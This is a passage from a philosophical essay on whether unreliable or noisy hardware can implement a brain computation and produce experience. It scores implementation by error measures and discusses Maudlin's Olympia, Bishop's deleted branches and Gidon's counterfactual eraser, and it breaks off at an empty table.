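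Similarly, a range of noise levels might be sufficient for a full migraine. A computer within that range would completely implement a sufficient computation, even if it differed from both the brain and the designer's plan. We can calculate the scores below for any target, but a low score against the wrong target would not indicate how much pain there was.

### Scoring a single step

When the target is deterministic, the simplest score is the whole-step reliability, which is the probability that every part takes the right value. For the noisy cells it is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

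If the target is probabilistic, there may be no single right next state, and we have to compare two sets of probabilities. One way is to take the difference between the two probabilities for each possible next state, ignore the minus signs, add up the differences and halve the total. The result is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

Here P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and the sum runs over every possible next state *s*. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no state is possible under both. The deterministic XOR machine gives the right next state a probability of 1 and the others 0, so its distance from the noisy cells is half of 0.0199 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 + 0.0001, which is 0.0199. When the target is deterministic, the distance equals the chance of a wrong step.

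Now suppose the target is a noisier machine, each of whose cells departs from the XOR rules twice in 100 steps. Its four probabilities are 0.9604, 0.0196, 0.0196 and 0.0004, and its distance from our cells is 0.0197. Our cells are less noisy than this target and noisier than the first, but they are almost equally far from both.

Quantum engineers already use measures of this kind, because their devices are always noisy. *Reliable Final Computational Results from Faulty Quantum Computation* (2007) defines the "implementation inaccuracy" of a device as a distance between the ideal computation and what the device does. *Logical accreditation* (2025) uses upper bounds on the total variation distance to certify the results of noisy quantum computers.

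### Right answers by chance

A cell that ignored its inputs and took its value from a fair coin would be right half the time without carrying out any rule. Let *r* be the probability that a part with two possible values takes the right one, and assume that the target requires each value equally often. Guessing then gives *r* = 0.5 and should score 0. The chance-corrected reliability, 2*r* − 1, is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect part and 0.98 for each of our cells.

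If Bostrom's gate with a switchable core is right 99% of the time, its score of 0.98 is the share of its outputs that come from the core. The other 2% are random, and half of those are right by chance. *Logical accreditation* treats the output of a quantum computation similarly, as a mixture of the ideal output and a noisy one. The actual output can differ from the ideal by less than the noisy share, because the noisy output may partly agree with the ideal. But a gate with no core and a built-in 99% tendency to be right also scores 0.98, so we can't distinguish it from Bostrom's gate by the score alone.

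If a part has *k* equally likely values, a random guess is right with probability 1/*k*, and the corrected score becomes (*r* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*). The XOR machine as a whole has four states, so its corrected score is (0.9801 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.973.

Mutual information is another way to account for outputs that are correct by chance. It measures, in bits, how much one can learn about the required output from the actual one. If the target requires 0 and 1 equally often and the part has the same reliability *r* for both, the mutual information is 1 + *r* log₂ *r* + (1 − *r*) log₂ (1 − *r*). For *r* = 0.99, that is about 0.92 bit, out of a possible 1.

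| Probability of right output, *r* | Chance-corrected reliability, 2*r* − 1 | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two scores are equal for perfect parts and coin tosses but differ in between. If "half implemented" means a corrected reliability of 0.5, a part must be right 75% of the time; if it means half a bit, about 89% of the time. It doesn't follow mathematically that half a migraine would exist at either level.

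A binary gate that is always wrong, as in the last row, perfectly implements a different rule. For example, an AND gate that is always wrong outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, which is the rule called NAND. The mutual information in the last row is a full bit because anyone who knew that the gate was always wrong could work out the right answer from its output. Mutual information therefore measures how closely the output depends on the required value, not whether the output is correct.

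A machine made of such parts can still implement the original target. Suppose both cells of the XOR machine are always wrong. They fail on all eight lines of the table under the original labels. If we swap the labels on the right cell only, so that its physical 1 stands for 0 and its physical 0 for 1, all eight lines become true. The left cell takes the opposite of the right cell's physical value, which is what the right cell now stands for. The right cell takes the opposite of the XOR, and the new label reverses it again.

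Chalmers requires only that some suitable mapping exist, so these cells fully implement the XOR machine. A degree of implementation based on that definition should also use the best permissible labelling. The measure must limit which labellings are permissible, or rocks would again score well.

The corrected score can also mislead if the target requires one value far more often than the other. If an AND gate's inputs are both 1 only once in 100 steps, a gate jammed to always output 0 is right 99 times in 100, like Bostrom's gate. Its 2*r* − 1 score would be 0.98, even though its output doesn't depend on its inputs. The mistake is to set the chance level at 0.5, when always guessing 0 would be right 99% of the time. With the chance level at 0.99, the jammed gate scores 0. Its mutual information is also 0, but even a perfect gate would only reach about 0.08 bit here, because its output is nearly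 always 0. One would have to divide mutual information by that maximum before comparing gates with different workloads.

### Why the chance of a perfect run is a bad measure

Multiplying the reliabilities of the steps in a run gives the probability that the whole run is free of errors, but this is a poor measure of the degree of implementation. For example, the noisy XOR machine gets through 100 steps without an error with probability 0.9801 to the power 100, or about 0.13.

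Suppose an emulation carries out 10^15 operations a second on hardware that errs once in 10^12 operations, which we would call good hardware. It still makes about 1,000 errors a second, so the chance of an error-free second is about 1 in 10^434. If we measured the degree of implementation by the chance of a perfect run, this computer would implement essentially nothing. It would need an error rate of around one in 10^18 operations to have an even chance of running for ten minutes without an error.

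The product also depends on the length of time we choose. The same computer has about a 37% chance of running for a millisecond without an error and a better than 99.9% chance of running for a microsecond without one, though its hardware is equally reliable throughout. If the amount of pain in each second fell as the product for the whole run fell, extending the run would reduce the pain in the part that had already happened.

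Multiplying across parts causes the same problem. Two noisy XOR machines that never interact are both right on 0.9801 × 0.9801, or about 96%, of steps. If each machine had a migraine, describing the two as one system would be no reason to think either migraine was milder. An average reliability per part and per step avoids both problems, as does an error rate per second.

A perfect run is also a stricter requirement than a correct final state. In the XOR machine, an error in one cell passes back and forth between the cells forever unless a second error cancels it. After 100 steps, each cell has about a 57% chance of being correct, and both are correct about 32% of the time. Only 13% of runs are correct throughout, so many of the runs that end correctly contain errors that were later cancelled. Someone who cares only about the result will use the 32% figure, but someone who thinks the experience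 consists of the steps along the way has reason to look at every step.

Even an average depends on what we count as a part. If an emulated neuron's update takes ten gate operations, each right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the update, the neuron is right about 90% of the time. But many mistakes are harmless. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* calls a fault "masked" if the final output is still acceptable. For example, if one input to an AND gate is 0, a fault in the other input makes no difference, because the output should be 0 either way. Engineers can also add error correction, which makes the larger parts more reliable than the gates inside them. If the target is a computation over neurons, the relevant error rate is the neurons', not the gates'.

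### Which situations to count

So far, every step has been equally likely to go wrong, but that isn't true when a fault is permanent. For example, the XOR machine with the stuck transition from (1, 1) on an input of 1 has otherwise perfect cells. Its score depends heavily on how we average, as this comparison with the noisy cells shows.

| Whole-step reliability | Noisy cells | One stuck transition |
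|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight transitions | 0.9801 | 0 |
| Average of the eight, weighted equally | 0.9801 | 0.875 |
| Weighted by use, when one input in 100 is a 1 | 0.9801 | about 0.998 |
| Weighted by use, in the run from (0, 0) with inputs 1, 0, 0 | 0.9801 | 1 |

The noisy cells are the better implementation by the first two scores, and the stuck machine is better by the last two. A worst-case score counts a rare failure as heavily as a constant one. A score weighted by use may not count a fault at all if its conditions never arise, which makes sense only if rules that are never used don't matter.

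*Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, 2026) proposes a worst-case condition. Each abstract state corresponds to a region of physical states, such as a range of voltages, with clear gaps between the regions. From every physical state in a region or within a small margin around it, the system must enter the correct next region with probability at least 1 − δ. If our cells are equally reliable at every voltage in the range, they meet the condition for any δ of 0.0199 or more. The stuck machine doesn't meet it for any δ below 1.

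This condition makes "reliably" precise and settles how to count situations once someone has drawn the regions. A chip that fails above 80 degrees doesn't meet the condition if its regions include hot states, but it may if they exclude them. The condition still gives a yes or no for each δ, and Dehghani doesn't argue for a particular δ as the limit. One could instead use the smallest δ that a system satisfies as a graded score, where lower is better.

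### Testing a machine by intervening on it

Some of a machine's faults may never appear in a log of its normal operation. An experimenter could find them by setting one part to a chosen value and watching what follows. In the XOR machine, if someone forces the right cell to 1, the left cell should be 1 on the next step, whatever would have happened otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues base their account of implementation on such interventions. They describe both the physical system and the computation as causal models, which are lists of variables with a mechanism that sets each one. The system implements the computation if interventions have the same effects in both models, once we translate the system's variables into a suitable form and group them. Intervening on the system, letting it run and translating the result must lead to the same state as translating the intervention and running the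 computation. They see this as a more precise version of Chalmers's idea that an implementation mirrors a computation's causal structure.

Exact agreement is again all or nothing, but Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, had already developed graded versions. They argue that scientific models are generally only approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is very useful even though no real gas obeys it exactly. They start with a distance between states and use it to define several distances between models. For the XOR machine, the number of wrong cells is a natural choice of distance between states. Each of their definitions then gives a different answer for the noisy cells, when applied to a single step:

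- The largest distance in any circumstances is 2. If we treat the noise as part of the circumstances, there are some in which both cells err.
- The expected distance, for the worst choice of intervention, is 0.02, because each of the two cells errs once in 100 steps.
- The probability of at least one wrong cell is 0.0199, and the probability of two is 0.0001.

The first of these is useless for noisy hardware because, under fixed labels, it gives the same result whether two cells both err once in 10,000 steps or at every step. The other two need probabilities. The expected distance counts every wrong cell, while the probability of a large discrepancy can exclude isolated errors and reflect only serious ones.

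One can also average over interventions. Beckers and colleagues allow a modeller to weight the physical ways of making a change by how likely they are. For example, somebody could in theory bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but this hardly ever happens if the heater has a fan. Similarly, a memory cell can hold a 1 at many voltages. Dehghani's condition covers all the voltages in the region, while this method would give little weight to the rare ones. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also uses a probability distribution over interventions, replacing exact agreement with a graded score that is zero for a perfect match.

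Beckers and colleagues let the choice of distance measure depend on the application. A researcher who cares about people's height but not their gender can give errors about gender a weight of zero. For an emulated patient, we would have to decide whether an error in a neuron involved in pain counts for more than one in a neuron involved in recognising faces. Those weights would have to come from a theory of what the pain depends on, since theories of causation can't supply them.

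Permissive translations are also a problem. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, which implies that if any translation is allowed, every neural network that meets some minimal conditions implements every algorithm for the task it performs. Roughly, the network must give the right outputs, be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and lose little information between its layers. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept this as a minimal notion of implementation, because even the strange translations would let someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. They say good explanations need stricter limits on translations.

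This is a problem for a computationalist. If a network implements every such algorithm, we can't tell from a high degree of implementation which of them, if any, is responsible for an experience. Limiting translations to those that help a scientist predict the network's behaviour wouldn't be enough, unless the same limits also matter for experience. The score is meaningful only if there are good reasons for the choice of mapping.

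### From implementation to experience

All the scores so far measure how closely a machine implements a computation, by how likely it is to take the right step, how far its behaviour is from the target's, or how much its outputs depend on what they should. A gate's mutual information is 0.92 bit whether or not anything conscious is made of such gates. Deriving an amount of pain from any of these scores requires a further principle that links implementation to pain.

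Kanai and Ma offer a principle of this kind. They argue that if consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organisation, any system with exactly the same organisation has the same conscious properties. By organisation, they mean the system's own states and transitions, and how its parts would respond to interventions. They admit that an exact match is too much to ask of real physical systems, so they add an approximate version:

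d_Q ≤ L · d_K

Here d_K is the distance between two systems' organisations, d_Q is the difference between their consciousness-related properties, and L is a positive constant. If the organisations differ by less than ε, the consciousness-related properties differ by less than Lε. An emulation close enough to a brain in organisation would therefore have nearly the same experience.

They assume this inequality, which they call stability, and note that the theorem follows from it immediately. They don't prove that consciousness is stable in this sense, and some views imply that it isn't. Suppose a migraine is fully present at any error rate up to one in 1,000 and absent above that. Two computers on either side of the threshold could be arbitrarily similar and still differ by a whole migraine, so no fixed L would work for all such pairs. One could preserve the inequality by defining d_K so that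 crossing the threshold counts as a large change in organisation, but that would require knowing where the threshold is.

They also leave d_K open. It might combine differences in transition probabilities, responses to interventions, information flow and several other things. The size of L is also unknown, and it matters a great deal. Suppose both distances run from 0 to 1, and that d_K for the noisy XOR cells is their total variation distance, 0.0199. If L is 1, the difference in experience is at most about 2% of the scale. If L is 50, the difference could be as much as 99.5% of the scale, so the theorem rules out almost nothing.

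Even a small L would only set an upper limit. The experience could still shrink steadily as errors become more common, or not change at all until they are quite frequent. The inequality also doesn't determine whether d_Q represents a change in what the migraine is like or in how much of it there is.

Noisy hardware also falls outside the case Kanai and Ma work out in detail, which covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and discrete time steps. Their notation allows for transition probabilities, but they say they have not established the extension to genuinely stochastic systems. And d_K compares how systems are organised, not what happens in a particular run. The faulty computer has the same organisation in its one error-free run as in the thousands that went wrong, so the limit on how far its experience could differ from the patient's is the same in every run.

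## Whether what did not happen can matter to experience

Any measure of reliability counts things that never happened. If a gate is right 99 times in 100, that describes what it would do on many occasions, most of which never arise. A score based on the whole rule table also counts states the machine never entered and inputs it never received. But a migraine hurts because of what is happening at the time, and it seems odd that there could be less pain because of events that never took place.

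We can state this objection as an argument:

1. What someone experiences during a period depends only on what physically happens in their brain or computer during that period.
2. Whether a system implements a computation depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances.
3. So what someone experiences does not depend on whether a system implements a computation.

If two computers do exactly the same things but only one of them implements the computation, the first premise implies that both produce the same experience. If the argument is sound, it counts against computationalism, and the faulty migraine computer produced as much pain in its error-free run as the reliable one did.

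### Activity and physical state

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) calls the first premise the supervenience thesis. Experiences happen at fairly definite times, such as a toothache at 12:05. Stimulating particular areas of the brain produces pains and visual experiences at that moment, and recordings show that certain types of brain activity accompany certain types of mental activity.

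Studies that stimulate or record the brain are good evidence that activity matters to experience, but not that only activity matters. A brain's wiring stays nearly the same during these studies, and nobody has compared two brains with identical activity and different wiring.

The premise is also stronger than the claim that two systems in exactly the same physical state have the same experience, which most computationalists would accept. A physical state includes the idle parts of a system, and a gate that sometimes errs presumably differs in structure from one that never does, even while both give the right output. The argument therefore needs the further claim that only the active parts matter to experience.

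Maudlin uses a pinball machine to argue against a possible computationalist reply, that any difference in what would have happened is itself a difference in physical activity. In his example, someone removes a few pins that the ball never touches. The ball still follows the same path for the same reasons, so the activity is unchanged, even though a different push would now have sent the ball through the gap.

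The second premise comes from Chalmers's reply to Putnam. If implementation didn't require strong conditionals, which cover what a system would do from states it never enters, a rock could implement the computation for a migraine. A computationalist can't simply drop this premise, but can still argue about which alternatives count.

### Olympia

Maudlin assumes that requirements of this kind exclude rocks. *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* points out that his argument doesn't need the claim that any complex object implements any automaton. Maudlin asks how little a machine could do while still running a program that is supposed to produce an experience, such as a toothache.

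The example uses Turing machines, which have a head that moves along a tape, reads the symbol at each place, and changes it or leaves it alone according to a table of rules. Maudlin's first machine, Klara, runs the toothache program in the ordinary way. Klara could be built from clockwork and be as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each of which stores one symbol by being full or empty.

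The second machine, Olympia, goes through the same run with far fewer moving parts. Maudlin builds it in four stages:

1. The starting tape is fixed, so one can work out in advance which trough Klara visits at each step. Maudlin lines up the troughs in that order. If Klara returns to a trough, a second trough stands at the later place in the row, and a pipe joins the two so that they fill and empty together.
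2. An arm travels along the row from left to right. Where Klara would have emptied a trough, the arm knocks open a drain. Where Klara would have filled one, a hose on the arm fills it. At other troughs, a barrier keeps the water out.
3. Each trough has a float, which a latch holds at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes.
4. For each step there is a complete copy of Klara, which a block of wood jams in the state Klara would be in at that step. A chain joins the block to the float. If the water is at the wrong level, the float moves and pulls out the block, so that this copy takes over and the arm stops.

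With only the first two stages, the arm does the same thing whatever is in the troughs, so it computes nothing of interest. The other two stages give Olympia the right response to every possible tape. Maudlin defines Olympia's state as the state of whichever copy is running or, if only the arm is moving, the state Klara would be in at that step. Olympia then satisfies every rule in the program's table.

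On the toothache tape, however, every float is already at the right level, so the chains hang slack and no gear turns in any copy of Klara. The only activity is the arm moving along, latches opening, and water running in and out.

### Changing machinery that does nothing

A computationalist seems committed to saying that the arm produces a toothache only when the idle copies are present, although the same things happen with or without them. Maudlin sharpens the problem with two smaller changes.

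Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy so that it doesn't touch them. If a copy's wooden block came out, its gears would jam against the metal. Olympia could no longer respond correctly to other tapes, so it would not be running the program, and the toothache should be gone. But on the toothache tape no block comes out, so the metal never touches anything.

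Or suppose the chains rust a little between runs, until they are so weak that they would snap instead of pulling out the blocks. The toothache is supposed to end at that point, though nothing else changes.

If implementation came in degrees, the rusting chains would be less puzzling in one respect, because the amount of toothache could fall gradually as each chain's chance of holding fell gradually from 1 to 0. But it would still be strange for rust on a chain that nothing pulls to reduce the toothache at all.

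The same problem arises for brains. Suppose every neuron in a person's brain fires in exactly the same pattern during two periods, but after the first period someone cuts a connection linking neurons that don't fire in either. A computationalist may have to say that the person was conscious during the first period but not the second.

One way to avoid this is to say that the arm alone also has a toothache. Computationalism allows this, since it gives only a sufficient condition for experience. Maudlin thinks that accepting it would remove what is essential to the theory, because the arm processes no information. Accepting it would also make reliability irrelevant, because if an arm that responds to nothing can have a full toothache, an error-free run on unreliable gates surely can too.

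Maudlin concludes that running a program is not sufficient for a mind. This leaves open that brains made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, and that a certain computational structure might be necessary for a mind. If it is necessary, the physical activity itself would have to support what the system would have done with different inputs. In Olympia, an arm carries out all the activity, and separate copies of Klara supply what would have happened otherwise.

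### Causes and dispositions

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that Olympia fails a condition for computing, which is that the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. In Klara, the water in a trough makes the head do one thing rather than another, whereas Olympia's arm would open the same drains whatever the troughs held, unless something stopped it.

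Olympia's water may cause something after all. When a latch opens above a full trough, the water holds the float up, and if the water were missing, the float would fall and the arm would stop. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing an interruption in this way makes the water a cause of what follows. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, also explain causation itself by what would have happened otherwise. On Lewis's account, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. On that view, Barnes's condition would still depend on counterfactuals.

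For unreliable hardware, the condition would distinguish between Bostrom's two kinds of gate. A gate with a built-in tendency to err would be computing whenever its output was correct. A gate with a core that can be switched on and off would not be computing on the steps it got right by luck while the core was off, even if every output in the run was correct.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, changes the theory of implementation instead. A disposition is a tendency a thing has because of how it is made, such as the fragility of a glass. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it wouldn't break if dropped, so a thing's dispositions don't always match what it would do. On Klein's account, computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the computing material. Extra structure is therefore unnecessary, and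 a system can implement a program's run on some inputs without being able to run the program on all of them.

Olympia's idle copies would then be irrelevant to whether it has an experience such as a toothache. Attaching or cutting the chains would not change whether the arm and troughs compute something, and the experience would not depend on a piece of metal that touches nothing.

*Olympia and Other O-Machines* accepts that Olympia computes, but classes it as one of Turing's O-machines, which get some of their answers in a single step from an "oracle" whose workings are not part of the machine. The paper puts machines that merely reproduce a pre-programmed series of changes in this class, even if they would have behaved like Turing machines in other circumstances. It distinguishes architectures by the basic operations on which someone could intervene. If this classification is right, Olympia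 is no threat to a computationalist who says only that machines with a Turing machine's architecture can be conscious.

Klein's view suits noisy hardware, because a gate's tendency to err is a disposition of the active gate itself. It is harder to say how many inputs a system must be able to handle. If one is enough, it is hard to rule out a mere recording, but if the system must handle all of them, idle machinery matters again.

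### Machines that can be derailed

In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah accepts that idle parts can matter. Feedback loops and if-then relations seem important for consciousness, and a computationalist can appeal to that intuition against Maudlin's. Mallah adds that idle parts still obey the laws of motion, so a gear that stays still because the forces on it cancel out would have moved if they hadn't. But the same is true of a rock, so this doesn't explain why these idle parts should matter.

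Mallah's other replies reduce the number of cases in which idle parts have to matter. One concerns a computer in a "straightjacket", an external monitor that compares the computer's states with a prescribed sequence and would force the computer back if it departed from that sequence. In the actual run the computer never departs from it, so the monitor never intervenes. The computer could not have done anything else because of the monitor, but it is physically just like an ordinary computer running the program.

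Mallah would leave the monitor out of the mapping and treat whatever it sends to the computer as a fixed series of inputs. The computer then implements a slightly different computation, one with extra inputs that happen to change nothing. Presumably it has the same experience as a computer without the monitor.

A second case is the derailable computation, which runs normally for some inputs but halts for others. For example, an electrical computer might blow a fuse if it enters certain states. Mallah suggests that such a computation may be so closely related to the full one that it gives rise to the same consciousness whenever it does not halt. If so, a machine would not need a correct response to every alternative, since it could halt for some of them.

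There has to be a limit on which cases one can choose to count. Imagine one row of switches that encodes a question and another that shows the right answer by default, because somebody left it that way. If we count only the actual question and cases in which a man called Bob comes along and sets the right answer, the second row could be said to compute the answer, even though Bob isn't coming. Mallah rejects this as trivial, since any switches anywhere could have shown the default answer.

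Mallah gives no measure of how closely related two computations must be. A machine that halts on one input in a million looks like a working machine with a fuse, while one that halts on every input but one, and follows a script on that one, looks more like Olympia's arm.

### Silent neurons

Kanai and Ma's definition includes a requirement much like Maudlin's suggestion. For a system to share the organisation of a conscious one, the parts that would produce the alternatives must also be "load-bearing" in what actually happens, meaning that they help produce the present state. Their example follows the same rules as the two-cell XOR machine. The machine reads and writes the right cell at every step, and forcing that cell to a different value would send the machine down a different path.

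Olympia's copies of Klara fail this test, because removing them would change nothing that happens. (The arm, which Kanai and Ma call the idle part, is the part that moves, so the condition works only if we apply it to the copies.) By this test, Olympia has no toothache, with or without the pieces of metal. What would have happened can still matter to experience, as long as the parts responsible for it are active during the run.

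Brains are a harder case, because many neurons are silent at any given moment. Kanai and Ma describe load-bearing parts in two ways, which can give different answers for silent neurons. The first is that the system reads and writes the part at every step. A silent neuron arguably qualifies, since silence is a value, like a 0 in a memory cell. The neuron still receives signals, and its neighbours respond to the fact that it sends none. The second is that removing the part would change the present activity. Many silent neurons would not qualify, because their neighbours would carry on exactly as before.

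If a neuron's silence can contribute to an experience, a slack chain may contribute too. Olympia's chains can be slack or taut, and each copy of Klara stays jammed because its chain is slack. If silence doesn't contribute, a neuron stops being part of what produces a migraine whenever it goes quiet, and becomes part of it again when it fires.

Looking at a longer period would avoid this flickering. A neuron that fires at some point in the ten minutes would then count throughout, while the copies of Klara, which never move, would not. But the condition doesn't specify how long the period should be, and a neuron that was silent for all ten minutes would still be idle. Whether a neuron is idle also depends on the scale, because a neuron that sends no signals still has electrical and chemical activity inside it. Kanai and Ma leave open the scale at which to divide a system into parts.

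Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's causal power over itself. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) explain in *Does neural computation feel like something?* that, on this theory, a brain could be highly conscious even if all its neurons were silent, provided they could still affect one another. This is close to the opposite of Maudlin's first premise.

### Deleting the roads not taken

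One might distrust intuitions about a machine as strange as Olympia. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion by making small changes to a more ordinary machine. A robot, R1, runs a program that copies the organisation of a system known to have experiences. It looks at an unchanging red square and keeps reporting the colour. Wherever the program branches, Bishop deletes a branch that the robot does not take. After enough deletions, R1 becomes R2, which goes through one fixed sequence of states whatever its input.

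The three-state machine that counts 1s is a small example. Given the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, it first goes from A to B because the first input is 1. We can replace the rule "go to B on 1, stay in A on 0" with "go to B". Once we have replaced the rules for the other three steps in the same way, the machine goes through B, C, C and A whatever inputs it receives.

If R2 sees no red, the robot's experience must change somewhere in the series. But each robot differs from the one before only in lacking a sequence of states that neither of them enters. Bishop finds it implausible that removing such a sequence could affect experience, and concludes that R1 and R2 experience the same thing. Under Putnam's labelling, any physical object goes through R2's sequence, so either experience is everywhere or running a program doesn't produce it.

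Chalmers objects that R2 has lost its sensitivity to input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies with a version of R1 in which the link from the camera has broken, so the memory holding the camera's image always contains a red square. This robot also reports red whatever is in front of it, and Bishop takes it as clear that the break does not affect its experience.

But the broken link removes only the robot's sensitivity to the outside world. Everything beyond the image memory would still respond to a different image if one appeared in that memory. Gidon and colleagues draw a similar distinction using glasses that turn everything green. The glasses stop a person from seeing other colours but leave the brain's colour processing intact.

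Bishop's deletions are also harder to carry out in a machine made of parts than in a list of bare states. If the XOR machine starts at (0, 0) and receives 1, 0, 0, it uses three of its eight transitions. The left cell copies the right cell, and in this run it copies both a 0 and a 1. The right cell responds to the left cell and the input, and the run includes three of the four combinations of those. So three of the five unused transitions rely only on responses that the run also uses. To delete these three, an engineer would have to alter cells that the run depends on, or add a device to override those cells.

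In ten minutes of a brain emulation, a typical gate would probably receive every possible pair of inputs many times. Most of what the emulation would have done in other circumstances would then depend on gates that were active during the run, rather than on idle machinery like Olympia's.

### Partial brains

Bishop borrows the form of the argument from Chalmers, who used it to defend computationalism. Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips one at a time. If the person's experience faded as this happened, they would still reason perfectly and describe bright red while experiencing only a dull pink. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.

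In comments that Mallah quotes in *The partial brain thought experiment*, Chalmers denies that this reasoning carries over to Bishop's robots. He thinks removing unused transitions would plausibly destroy the robot's beliefs gradually, so no intact believer would be left to be mistaken. He admits that it is hard to see how sensitivity to what did not happen could affect consciousness, but thinks it equally hard to see how any physical property could.

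Mallah doesn't think this is enough. An engineer could fix the activity of the visual areas and leave alone the areas that form beliefs about experience. The beliefs would survive, but they would be false if the colours had gone. Mallah therefore gives up the assumption that people cannot be so badly wrong about their own experience.

The argument for giving it up starts with removing parts of a brain instead of replacing them. Suppose someone takes away small pieces of a brain one by one, and by extraordinary luck the remaining part keeps receiving exactly the signals that the missing pieces would have sent. Its experience cannot stay the same to the end, because the last few cells could not support it, and it is implausible that all of the experience vanishes at a single step. So the experience must become more and more partial. The remaining brain can't notice the loss, since everything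 in it happens as it would have in the whole brain.

Mallah illustrates this with addition. An intact brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and finds that there was nothing to carry. A partial brain might add only the tens digits, 2 and 4, to get 6, and receive a signal from outside that there was nothing to carry. It would believe that it had added two-digit numbers, even though it knew nothing about 3 plus 5.

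Mallah argues that, for a computationalist, a part that puts out a fixed sequence of signals is no better than a missing part. Bishop's series of robots is then a series of smaller and smaller partial brains, whose experience can disappear bit by bit without anyone noticing. Chalmers's original argument about silicon chips assumes that experience cannot disappear in this way, so Mallah accepts that computationalism loses the support of that argument.

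The reply works best for parts that have stopped responding to anything. A gate that has lost one of its four responses still responds correctly to the other three pairs of inputs, so it is neither intact nor missing, and Mallah doesn't say how much such a gate contributes. The partial experiences here also have less content. A partial brain might keep the throbbing of a migraine and lose the nausea, which isn't the same as having a smaller quantity of the whole migraine.

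### Replaying a brain's activity

Gidon and colleagues built a simulation in which a device removes alternative possible activity without changing the activity that actually occurs. Their artificial brain has five identical neurons in a ring, each of which receives signals from the three before it. Two input nodes connect a light sensor to two of the neurons. Green light switches on both nodes and all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switches on only one node and only one neuron fires. They ask the reader to treat this response as a stand-in for whatever computation the reader thinks is sufficient for an experience.

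They recorded the voltage of every neuron under green light and then replayed the recording into the same neurons. The replay uses a simulated voltage clamp, which compares each neuron's voltage with the recorded value and injects only the current needed to correct any difference, instead of simply overwriting the voltage.

| Light | Clamp | Neurons that fire | What the clamp does |
|---|---|---|---|
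| Green | Off | All five | Nothing |
| Red | Off | One | Nothing |
| None | Replaying green | All five | Supplies the missing signals from both nodes |
| Red | Replaying green | All five | Supplies the missing signal from one node |
| Green | Replaying green | All five | Nothing |

When the light is green, the clamp injects no current even if it is on, and the neurons make one another fire just as they do when it is off. But with the clamp on, the network can no longer respond differently to different colours, because the clamp would force the same activity under any light. Gidon and colleagues call the device a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that if experience depends on the computation, a device that does nothing to a brain can change or even abolish its experience.

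They see this as a challenge to the idea that consciousness arises from computation. They suggest that "natural" counterfactuals may be what matters instead. These depend on a brain's composition, structure and dynamics, and nobody can erase them without physically changing the brain. They also think the main risk with AI is ascribing consciousness to machines that don't have it, rather than failing to recognize it in machines that do.

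The simulation shows that the set-up is coherent, and in particular that a clamp can rule out every alternative while injecting nothing. It can't provide evidence about what five simulated neurons feel, so the paradox depends on the argument.

That argument is open to Mallah's reply about the straightjacket. We can treat the clamp's current as one more input to the neurons. Even with the clamp in place, only one neuron would have fired if the light had been red and the clamp had injected nothing. Gidon and colleagues argue that the clamp belongs to the machine, because it determines which states the machine can reach. Both descriptions can be correct, since the neurons with the clamp run a trivial computation and the neurons alone run the original one with an extra input. If running the right computation is enough for an experience, it shouldn't matter that the neurons also belong to a larger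 system that runs a trivial one.

The appeal to natural counterfactuals doesn't clearly favour brains over computers, either. A computer's chips also have a composition and structure that determine what they would do, and a clamp that injects nothing leaves both unchanged.

Gidon and colleagues compare their clamp to a device in a 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones has decided to commit an immoral act, and someone plants a device in his brain that will make him do it if he changes his mind. Jones commits the act of his own accord, and the device stays idle. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Many people find this convincing because of how the act actually came about. Someone who takes the same view of the five neurons will think that an idle clamp does not change their experience.

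On noisy hardware, the clamp would rarely be idle. Gidon and colleagues note that living neurons are noisy, so the replay would have to replace whatever noise occurs with the recorded noise. A similar device on the faulty migraine computer would have to step in at every error, so it would do nothing only in an error-free run. It could also make the computer go through the right states on every attempt, which would make the computer look perfectly reliable even though it could not respond to anything.

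### Missing branches and unreliable branches

The clamped computer lacks the responses it would need if something were different, while the faulty one has them all but each is unreliable. Either defect can reduce counterfactual robustness. A system has this property if it would also have made the right transitions from states and inputs that did not occur.

Maudlin's argument is much stronger against the claim that missing branches matter than against the claim that a noisy gate's tendency to err matters. In Olympia, the alternatives depend on idle machinery, which can be removed without affecting the arm. The tendency to err is a property of a gate that is active during the run. Under both Klein's view and Kanai and Ma's condition, that tendency could matter. Someone who accepts the strict form of the first premise, that only activity counts, will still say that the tendency makes no difference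 in an error-free run.

To put both defects into one number, we can multiply the chance *r* of a right response to each combination *c* of state and input by a weight *w*, and add up the results:

D = Σ w(c) · r(c)

The weights sum to 1 and set how much each alternative counts. Three versions of the XOR machine show how much the choice of weights matters. All three are meant to carry out the run that starts at (0, 0) with inputs 1, 0, 0. The first is the machine with noisy cells, and the second is the one with a single stuck transition, from (1, 1) on an input of 1. The third is clockwork and goes through (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) whatever happens to it.

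| What counts | Noisy cells | One stuck transition | Clockwork |
|---|---|---|---|
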